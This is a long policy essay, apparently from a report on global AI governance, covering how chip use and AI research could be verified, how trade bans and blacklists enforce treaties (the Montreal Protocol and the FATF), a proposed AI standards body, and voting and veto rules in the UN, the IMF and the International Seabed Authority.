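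Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 km. Several servers could show roughly where it is without anyone entering the building. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Existing chips probably do not protect their keys well enough against a determined government. Inspectors could count chips by hand without any new technology, but only if governments let them in.

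### Checking what the chips are doing

A register of chips does not show whether they are serving customers or training a prohibited model. Data centres would therefore keep accounts of chip time, much as nuclear plants keep accounts of plutonium. The operator would record each job, and inspectors would confirm as many of the records as they can. The operator would then show that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a banned training run.

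Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm 95% of them. That leaves 360,000 chip-hours unexplained. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a good AI chip, the unexplained hours could supply about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is about 1/2,000 of the 10²⁷ operations that Forethought's proposal would allow without special permission. A single data centre with this many unexplained hours could not hide a run that large, though many acting together might.

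The most direct way inspectors could check the records is to repeat some of the jobs and see whether the results match. If false records cover 1% of a data centre's jobs, repeating 300 jobs chosen at random would expose at least one false record about 95% of the time. But the operator will not want foreigners to see its code, so inspectors would have to repeat the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and none yet exist for this purpose.

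Another method is to limit the connections between chips, so that groups of perhaps 128 could communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Answering a customer's question sends out only a little text, but training a very large model across many groups usually means repeatedly exchanging updates to hundreds of billions of numbers, which a slow connection would make impractical. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because inspectors would not need to see any code. Better methods of training across distant computers would make the limit less effective.

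A third possibility is to attach a secure processor to each chip to save samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Simpler measurements, such as electricity use, would be less intrusive but probably too easy for a capable government to fake.

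Their survey concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they were willing to allow enough access. Most of the technical methods still needed years of work, but physical inspection could often replace them. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need no new technology, and they can reveal things a chip register cannot, such as a plan to build an undeclared data centre.

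### Limits on research are harder to check

Limits on chips may not be enough, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research, but leaves open which kinds to ban. It lists 28 possible measures, several of which support compliance without directly checking it, and concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem.

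The amounts of compute involved explain why. A study Scher cites found that developers needed only modest computing power for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models. That is more computing power than most consumers own, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In the data centre described above, the unexplained 5% of chip time would be harmless under a limit on large training runs, but could support a good deal of research.

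However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. Researchers need bigger computers to find out which ones matter, and inspectors are more likely to be watching those computers. Scher therefore recommends checking training runs on monitored computers for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still make discoveries, but it would have trouble using them in the largest data centres.

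The people may be easier to find than the computers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview them, reward those who report violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems least applicable to a government project, because its staff would be following orders and would not expect to be prosecuted.

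AI could undermine these methods by replacing the researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need computers but few experts, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might inform on it. Inspectors could use software to monitor AI systems more closely than anyone would accept for people, but only on computers they know about. An agreement on research would be easier to verify if governments made it before AI could do most of the work.

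### Limits on inspectors

An inspectorate that can find secret sites is also useful to spies. After the Gulf War, the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The resolution required Iraq to accept the destruction "unconditionally", as quoted in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, by a former UNSCOM chief inspector. Governments lent the commission many of its experts. In January 1999, American officials told newspapers that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Inspectors had left Iraq a few weeks earlier, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

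Iraq had obstructed inspections for years, so espionage was not the only problem. But the espionage supported Iraq's claim that the inspectors worked for its enemies, and it gave other governments a reason to be wary. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. This makes divided loyalty less likely, but it does not protect inspectors from a powerful member that can have their director dismissed.

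A new inspectorate would face a similar temptation, because it would need intelligence from governments to find undeclared sites, and those governments would want something in return. The safest rule would let it accept information but forbid it from sharing what its inspectors learn in exchange. It would also need its own analysts to check each tip, since a government could use a false one to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory.

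Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention protects against abuse of inspections. Inspectors may only establish facts about a possible violation, and must do so in the least intrusive way that works. The accuser may send an observer only if the accused state agrees, though the final report records any refusal. The report goes to every member, not just the accuser. Afterwards the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the cost.

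AI companies and governments would have more to lose from an inspection than most chemical plant owners, because a copy of a model's weights could be worth more than the building that houses them. Scher suggests that software could review a company's code and show human inspectors only possible violations. This would protect secrets well if it worked, but both sides would have to trust the software. If only one side knew about a flaw, it could cheat or steal secrets without the other noticing.

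Governments could also turn these methods against their own people. Scher warns that a careless system could assist political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Some of his 28 measures, such as software that monitors employees and searches of private computers, are riskier than others. For searches, he suggests requiring a warrant from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. Interviews are harder to make safe. He proposes that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee them to prevent misconduct. But a researcher who had worked on a secret government project would then have to reveal it in front of that government, so a lawyer chosen by the researcher would be a better witness.

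Rules on secrecy also have to account for leaks. The IAEA sent its November 2026 report on Iran to member states in confidence, and the Associated Press soon reported what was in it. An AI inspectorate should expect anything it sends to all its members to leak. It could tell them whether a data centre had kept to its limits and why inspectors thought so, but the centre's code and weights should never leave the building.

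## How could it enforce its rules without an army?

A global body without an army can try to deter countries from breaking its rules by asking governments, banks and companies to stop doing business with those it catches. This has worked well against countries that need foreign goods or money, but it works badly when a country can do without them or expects to gain something enormous by breaking the rules.

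### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L), so complying is then the better choice.

| Gain if missed (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% |
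| 1,000 | 30 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |

Suppose a country would gain 10 points by secretly making a banned chemical, but would end up 30 points worse off if it were caught and other countries stopped trading with it. It will comply if it thinks the chance of detection is above 25%. If the gain is 1,000 points, the same penalty deters only when detection is almost certain. A decisive military lead could be worth that much, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* treats the chance of such a lead as the strategic value of superintelligence. To deter a country at a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would again have to be three times the gain, and it is hard to think of a trade sanction that would hurt a great power that much.

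The formula optimistically assumes that the enforcers punish every breach they detect. If they act on only a share q of them, then p × q has to exceed the threshold. A 50% chance of detection and a 60% chance of action give a 30% chance of punishment, which is enough for the small prize. For the large prize, even 98% chances of both are too low, because they give only a 96% chance of punishment.

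It also assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the prize, but a trade ban does not take away a weapon that already works. If the cheat keeps G and loses L as a penalty, deterrence requires p to be greater than G/L, which is 33% for the small prize. For the large prize, no chance of detection is high enough, because even a cheat who is certain to be punished gains 1,000 points and loses only 30. Economic penalties therefore have to take effect before the cheat has won.

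AI Frontiers suggests that rivals may be likely to detect a superintelligence project early by watching energy use, because it would need so much computing power. Even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to foreign spies. So p may be fairly high, but 97% is a demanding standard, as Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed.

The formula does not measure trust. Wagman (2026) accordingly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could make a workable pact without it, using shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each would still need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

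### Trade bans and the ozone layer

The strongest example of enforcement through trade is the protection of a commons, the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying it. Every country gained from using them and shared the damage with all the others. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as its members later tightened it, required richer countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to a quarter of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, except for uses the members agreed were essential.

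Article 4 restricts trade with countries that stay out. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing them from non-members. They would discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making the chemicals, and refuse new aid or credit for plants that would produce them there. A non-member could be exempted from the bans on trade in the chemicals and products only if it supplied data showing that it fully complied with the limits and a meeting of the members found that it did.

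Trade penalties can bring every country into a treaty, but they have to be large. In Barrett's ten-country model, the treaty stopped at three members. Suppose that each member now refuses to trade with outsiders, and that each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 1,500 points but leaves the member's unchanged. The fourth country still gives up 600 points by joining, but it avoids a loss of 4,500. The tenth gives up 12,600 and avoids a loss of 13,500, so all ten join and none gains by leaving. If each refusal took away only 900 points, the treaty would stop at seven members, because the reward for staying out grows faster than the loss from the bans.

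Developing countries had used few of these chemicals and wanted refrigerators too, so threats alone would have given them little reason to join. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) also provides for a Multilateral Fund that pays their agreed extra costs of complying. Richer members finance the fund in the proportions used for the UN's own budget, and a committee with balanced representation of both groups oversees the spending.

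The duties are mutual. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other members must then consider the case at their next meeting, and they may not use the non-compliance procedure against that country until they do.

### Tightening the limits by vote

The members can also make the limits stricter for everyone, including those that object. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that it also wins a double majority, meaning a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, normally six months after official notice, so on this narrow subject the treaty gives its members supranational power over one another.

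The original rule required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the heaviest users could together have blocked a stricter limit. The 1990 amendment replaced this requirement with the double majority.

Suppose 150 developing countries and 45 richer ones vote. Two-thirds of 195 is 130, which the developing countries could reach alone, but they would also need 23 of the richer countries. Even if all 45 richer countries voted together, they would need another 85 votes, which is already more than half of the developing countries. With these numbers, the two-thirds rule already protects developing countries, so the second majority mainly protects the richer ones, which pay for the fund and would otherwise be easy to outvote.

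Members cannot add a new chemical this way. They need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. However, Article 4 treats a country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical as an outsider for trade in that chemical, so a country that refuses faces trade bans. A member may also leave with a year's notice after four years under the first limits, but it would then face the bans too. The treaty formally leaves these choices to each country, but the bans put considerable pressure on countries to accept the limits and stay.

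### What the ozone treaty achieved

Every country has ratified the protocol, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances and that the ozone layer is on course to recover.

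In 2016 the members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which extends the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate but do not harm ozone. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), by the treaty's own Ozone Secretariat, reports that almost all parties met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

It is hard to say how much of this the trade bans caused. The fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes helped, and Barrett suspected that the early treaty required little that its members would not have done anyway. There is some broader evidence for trade measures. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties with a trade component were much likelier to have their intended economic and social effects. Governments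 may include such penalties mainly where agreement is already easy, which would exaggerate their apparent effect. Still, universal membership matches what the model predicts for a treaty with strong trade bans, and the model predicts the opposite without them.

The best-known breach involved CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2010, but in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to roughly their earlier level. Exposure was enough without a trade ban, probably because the culprits were private firms whose profits meant little to the Chinese government, which made its G small. But the breach took about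 six years to be discovered, which would be far too slow for a race.

Similar problems persist. KT Press describes a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and what monitors find in the air. HFC-23 is a by-product of making other refrigerants. According to KBC, African campaigners told the members' meeting in November 2026 that illegal and mislabelled refrigerants were putting technicians at risk.

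Underfunding may be a larger weakness than cheating. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the members approved $695 million. That is 28% less than the $965 million they provided for the previous three years, and little more than half the panel's lower estimate. Since developing countries' duties depend on payment, a shortfall gives them a legal excuse to miss their targets.

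### Blacklists without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, shows that a body can exert strong pressure with even less formal authority. It has no founding treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration (Trager, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

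FATF reviewers assess whether a country has the right laws and, using eleven defined outcomes, whether its regulators apply them. They do not inspect banks for violations. Countries with serious failings go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". The FATF expects its members to apply extra scrutiny to transactions involving blacklisted countries.

Banks impose most of the punishment. Suppose a bank earns $10 million from its customers in a small listed country, and a mistake there could bring a fine of $2 billion. By the deterrence formula, the bank should leave if it thinks the chance of that fine is above 0.5%. A mistake might also end the relationships with other banks that it needs to handle dollars. Trager says banks often stop working in blacklisted countries altogether, which largely cuts those countries off from the world's financial system, while grey-listed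 countries face higher costs and less investment.

Trager considers the FATF especially effective at changing what states do. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. These figures show that governments adopt the rules, which is easier than reducing money laundering. Pakistan, for example, went on the grey list in 2018, passed a series of new financial laws and came off the list in 2022. But North Korea continued to build nuclear weapons after it went on the black list in 2011.

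The lists' power also makes them hard to control. The FATF's forty members write standards for some 200 jurisdictions, and a country that thinks its listing is unfair cannot appeal to a court. Pakistan complained that politics had influenced its case, and in 2021 India's foreign minister said that Indian efforts had helped to keep Pakistan on the list. Banks that leave a country also cut off customers who did nothing wrong. In 2021 the FATF began to study the unintended harm from its standards, including closed accounts, barriers to banking for the poor, and governments' use of the rules against charities.

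The FATF is therefore only partly accountable. Its standards are public and it publishes its reasons for listing a country, but non-members cannot penalise it, and the banks do not answer to it. A new body on this model could do better at little expense by giving listed countries a right of appeal to a panel outside the membership and reporting how each listing affected ordinary people.

### A standards body for AI

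In 2023, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed with Harack and other colleagues an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors.

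Sanctions cost the country imposing them some trade, so each country would rather leave them to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Suppose a member would lose 5 points in sales by cutting off an offender, but 50 points by losing its own certificate. It will enforce the rules as long as it expects most other members to do so. States would then have to act together to let an offender go unpunished, rather than to impose the punishment, as is normally the case.

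Aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator does not meet them. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they satisfy the same standards. This is evidence that the two leading AI powers accept conditional access in a technical field, though neither expects a military advantage from lax airline safety, as it might from AI.

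Trager returned to the idea in his *Foreign Affairs* article of December 2026, after a year in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. He sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months through a summit or ministerial declaration. Its standards might include:

- a ban on developing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure
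- monitoring and safety tests by third parties
- strict supervision of AI systems that develop their successors with little human involvement, and the ability to stop them.

Anyone could check whether a country had adopted these rules by reading its laws. Members could withhold advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models from countries that had not. Several members would control a step in the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The Netherlands could hold back the lithography machines that print chips, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials.

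Checking what companies do is harder. According to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, Trager would give cloud providers the role that banks have in finance. They would analyse activity on their computers and report violations. Because every member would impose the same duty, no provider would fear losing customers to a laxer rival. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank can stop serving a small country and lose little business, while a leading AI developer may be one of a cloud company's largest customers. Some companies, such as Google, both rent out computers and develop frontier models, so they would have to report on themselves.

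Trager wants the United States and China, which hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. They would have to obey the same rules as everyone else. But if consensus means that every core member must agree, either country could block its own listing. The FATF has put its own members Turkey and South Africa on the grey list, so a seat doesn't necessarily protect a country, but neither has nearly as much influence as the United States or China.

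According to the summary, Trager also thinks the body would be worth having even if both powers stayed out at first, because their companies would have to meet its standards to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr similarly argue that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU should open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. This could well change what companies sell abroad, but it would have less effect on what they build at home, because a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and submit a safer one for audit.

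### Where market pressure fails

Trade pressure is weakest against a state that can supply itself, which China cannot yet do in AI. US firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%, according to Foreign Affairs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers could not copy American models and methods. By that estimate, ending all such copying would set China back about seven months, a real delay but not enough to stop a determined government.

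A country's existing chips also keep working after exports stop. If it already has enough to finish a dangerous project within a year, a ban on new shipments comes too late. The members could deny it repairs and upgrades, but a government that expected to win the race within the year might not care.

Other states cannot be excluded because the states excluding them would suffer too much. The political scientist Michael McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade and hurt firms in close partners such as Taiwan. He doubts that developing countries would give up cheap Chinese goods and AI models because the United States asked them to. Excluding the United States would be at least as hard for its allies, many of which rely on it for defence as well as computing.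 In the formula, the chance q that members act on a breach is therefore lowest for the states whose breaches matter most.

McFaul also points out that China would lose more by invading Taiwan because it depends on world trade, and would have less to lose if it were independent of the American economy. Likewise, the threat of any sanction restrains a country while it still has trade to lose. Once members impose the sanction in full, they have little left to threaten, and the country has a strong reason to build its own supplies. Partial and reversible penalties, like the FATF's grey list, leave members with more to threaten.

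Most of these measures would not reach a secret military project. The 2023 proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager accepts that his later plan could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections. Stronger measures would need another source of authority, such as a Security Council decision or a treaty that permits force against AI facilities.

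Controls on chips may still help against a state that penalties alone would not deter, because they can make cheating less likely to succeed. Suppose victory is worth 1,000 points, and a lack of chips leaves a secret project with only a 5% chance of winning even if nobody notices it. An undetected project is then worth 50 points on average. With a penalty of 30, the chance of detection needed to deter the state falls from 97% to about 63%. Inspectors might reach that figure, but only if the controls began years before the race neared its end.

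## Who should hold the votes and the vetoes?

Before a global body can cut off a country's trade or chip supply, its members have to agree. If each member has a veto, any of them can block a penalty against itself, whether fair or unfair. Majority rule lets the body act against violators, but the states it most needs may refuse to join if others can outvote them.

Suppose five great powers vote on penalties. Each independently has a 90% chance of supporting a justified penalty and a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified one. The exception is that a power accused of a breach always votes against penalizing itself.

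| Votes needed | Justified penalty on an outsider passes | Unjustified penalty on an outsider passes | Justified penalty on one of the five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Any four | 92% | 0.7% | 66% |

If a penalty needs only four of the five votes, the five powers can punish one of their own. Each is still well protected, because an unjust penalty on it would need the votes of all four others, which happens less than 0.2% of the time in this example. But that figure assumes independent votes, and governments do not vote independently. Under the any-four rule, two close allies could always save each other, while a power with the other four allied against it would have almost no protection.

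### Why the Security Council has a veto

The Soviet Union expected to be in that isolated position in 1945. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin agreed on a voting formula for the new United Nations at Yalta that February. Stalin wanted protection against a Western majority. Roosevelt needed the consent of the US Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, partly because senators feared it could commit American troops. When smaller states led by Australia tried to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference, the great powers replied that there would be no organisation without it. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft charter to make the point.

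Another argument for the veto was that, in practice, a majority vote to use force against a great power would have meant a world war.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which all hold vetoes, has ever left the UN. The League of Nations' Council also required unanimity, which let any member block a decision, but Japan, Germany and Italy still left. A veto may therefore be necessary but not sufficient to keep a great power in.

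The Security Council now has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms, and each member has one vote. A decision needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members under Article 27 of the UN Charter, which *The Security Council* quotes. Procedural matters need only the nine votes, and in practice an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

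### How much power a vote carries

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a measure of voting power in 1954. In their model, members vote yes one at a time, in random order, until the proposal has enough support to pass. The member whose vote provides the last support needed is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

A permanent member of the Security Council has roughly 105 times the power of an elected member, if power is measured as the share of voting orders in which a member is pivotal. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* works through the count. An elected member is pivotal only if it votes ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! (8 × 7 × … × 1) possible orders for the eight earlier voters and 6! for the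 six later ones. Dividing 84 × 8! × 6! by the 15! orders of the whole Council gives 4/2145, or about 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 40/2145, and the permanent members share the rest equally, so each has 421/2145, or about 19.6%.

The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* restates the rule as a weighted vote, which makes this gap less surprising. In this version, each permanent member has 7 votes, each elected member has 1, and a proposal needs 39. If one permanent member votes no, all the others together can reach only 38.

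Adding elected seats hardly changes the balance. Until 1965 the Council had six elected members and needed seven votes to pass a decision. The same calculation gives those six a combined 1.3% of the power, compared with 1.9% for today's ten. Requiring two permanent members to block a decision would make far more difference. Each elected member's share would rise from 0.2% to 1.6%, while each permanent member's would fall only from 19.6% to 16.8%.

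Gould and Rablen (2016) reached a similar conclusion when they compared eleven reform proposals by their effects on fairness and efficiency. Only two, a weaker veto and a single seat for the European Union, clearly improved on the present Council. Some of the others might make the problems worse.

The index treats every voting order as equally likely, so it leaves out alliances, bribes, threats and the embarrassment of an unpopular veto. It is better for comparing rules than for predicting votes.

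### Attempts to restrain the veto

Governments have had little success in changing the Security Council's veto rule because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members. They have mostly tried to work around the veto or make it politically harder to use.

In 1950 the General Assembly decided that it could recommend collective action, including force, when a veto stopped the Council from acting. It used this procedure after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia vetoed a resolution against the invasion, but it could not veto the decision to call an emergency session of the Assembly, because that decision was procedural. The Assembly then voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia ignored the demand, which was not binding.

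France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. More than a hundred states have signed a related code of conduct, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Since April 2022, the Assembly has met to debate every veto within ten working days. Other states can demand reasons in these debates, but they cannot impose a penalty or overturn the veto.

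### Votes in proportion to money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives more votes to members that contribute more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, a simple majority can approve loans and many other matters, while major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that the United States has had 16.5% since 2016. The other members together have 83.5%, so they cannot reach the 85% threshold without US support.

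The American veto thus results from the size of the country's vote share, and the treaty does not mention it. A drop of less than two percentage points in that share could end the veto. Boston University researchers calculated that strictly applying the Fund's own formula would cut the American share to 13.99% and raise China's from 6.08% to 13.84%, though they consider this politically impossible for now. Boston University (2025) also notes that changing the formula requires 85% of the votes, so the United States can block changes that would threaten its veto. Amending the founding treaty requires the same 85%, along with three-fifths of the members, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*.

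A high threshold protects a large member by letting it block proposals, but it can also reduce that member's overall voting power. Suppose one member has 40 votes and six others have 10 each. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the large member's Shapley-Shubik index, a measure of voting power, is 4/7, or 57%. If it needs 85%, the large member can block anything, but so can any two of the others, and its index falls to 2/7, or 29%. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Dennis Leech that found the same pattern at the IMF. The United States has much more power than its share of the votes, but that power declines steeply as the threshold rises, and the 85% rule severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions.

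A government's veto can also pass to its legislature. In 2023 IMF members approved a 50% increase in the money they commit to the Fund. In April 2026 the increase still needed approval from the US Congress, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that the increase would leave voting shares, and so the American veto, unchanged.

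Weighted votes give a large state a reason to join and to pay, but the weights need to change as the world economy does. A new body could recalculate them every five years by a formula in its founding treaty, without a vote. The founders would have to settle the formula before anyone knew who would gain. Forethought's proposed AGI project would initially give the United States more than three times its voting share at the IMF.

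Other bodies combine weighted votes with equality between groups. The World Bank's agency for insuring foreign investment adds "parity votes" that give two categories of member equal voting power regardless of how much capital each has contributed, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025). The Montreal Protocol's double majority has a similar effect without weighting anyone's vote.

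### A council of chambers for the seabed

The International Seabed Authority goes further in protecting groups. It governs the minerals of the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, including potato-sized nodules of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the Pacific floor. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls these minerals the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim them, and all must share the benefits of mining them.

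The United States and several other industrial countries rejected the original terms. They thought that developing countries would outvote them, that the Authority would compete with their companies, and that a later conference could change the system without their consent. The *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994) changed the terms to persuade these countries to join.

The Authority's Assembly gives every member one vote, but most power lies with a Council of 36. For voting, most of the Council's members belong to one of four chambers.

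| Chamber | Members |
|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 states that use or import a large share of the minerals |
| Investors | 4 of the 8 states that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 major exporters of the same minerals from their own territory |
| Developing states | 6 that represent special interests, such as island or landlocked states, plus the developing countries among 18 regional members |

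The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes and cannot pass if a majority in any chamber opposes it. If everyone votes, it normally takes 13 of the 36 members to block a decision, but three investors could block it alone, even if the other 33 members supported it. No single state has a veto. According to UNCLOS Debate, the Nixon administration suggested voting by chambers in 1970 to protect minorities while keeping majority rule. In *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, Wolfrum (1995) explains that the changes were necessary to widen acceptance of the system, and asks whether other economic organisations should copy it.

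The rule for mining plans works the other way round and favours the miners. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors could therefore save a plan that the other 34 members opposed. If the Council doesn't decide within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan passes. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same kind of default to favour inspectors, since challenge inspections go ahead unless a large majority stops them.

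The Council can adopt the detailed rules for mining only by consensus, so any of its 36 members can delay them. In practice, the Authority takes most of its other decisions by consensus too, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Structure and Functioning* (2022). A state may demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, but the Council missed the deadline. The Council ended its latest session without adopting the rules, while the number of countries calling for a moratorium or pause reached 46, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

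### The mining arm that never mined

The 1982 plan also gave the Authority its own mining arm, the Enterprise, which was to extract minerals on behalf of humanity. Companies that applied to mine would offer a second site of similar value, which the Authority could reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, and companies would have to sell the Enterprise their technology.

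The 1994 agreement kept the Enterprise but removed most of what would have made it strong. States no longer have to pay for any of its mines. It must begin through joint ventures, follow the same rules as private contractors, and look for technology on the open market. A company that gave up a reserved site has the first right to partner with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply for the site within 15 years, the company may do so, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership in good faith.

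The Authority's staff carry out the Enterprise's functions until it becomes independent. In July 2026 the Enterprise still had only an interim director-general, and members had not yet made it fully operational. It would probably have had little to do anyway, since no one has yet begun mining the seabed commercially. But its history shows how a treaty can keep a global owner in name while denying it money and equipment.

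### The American licences

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never joined the Authority, because ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The agreement effectively reserves a seat for the United States among the consumers on the Council. When the Assembly elected new Council members in July 2026, Italy agreed to give up its seat if the United States joined.

The American government has instead begun to license mining itself, under a law that Congress passed in 1980 as a temporary measure. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up licensing. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm,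 The Metals Company, applied the day after this change for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. The Authority has assigned part of this area to the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that American claims in the main Pacific mining zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts there. Some of the American claims overlap with one another or with sites the Authority holds in reserve. NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this.

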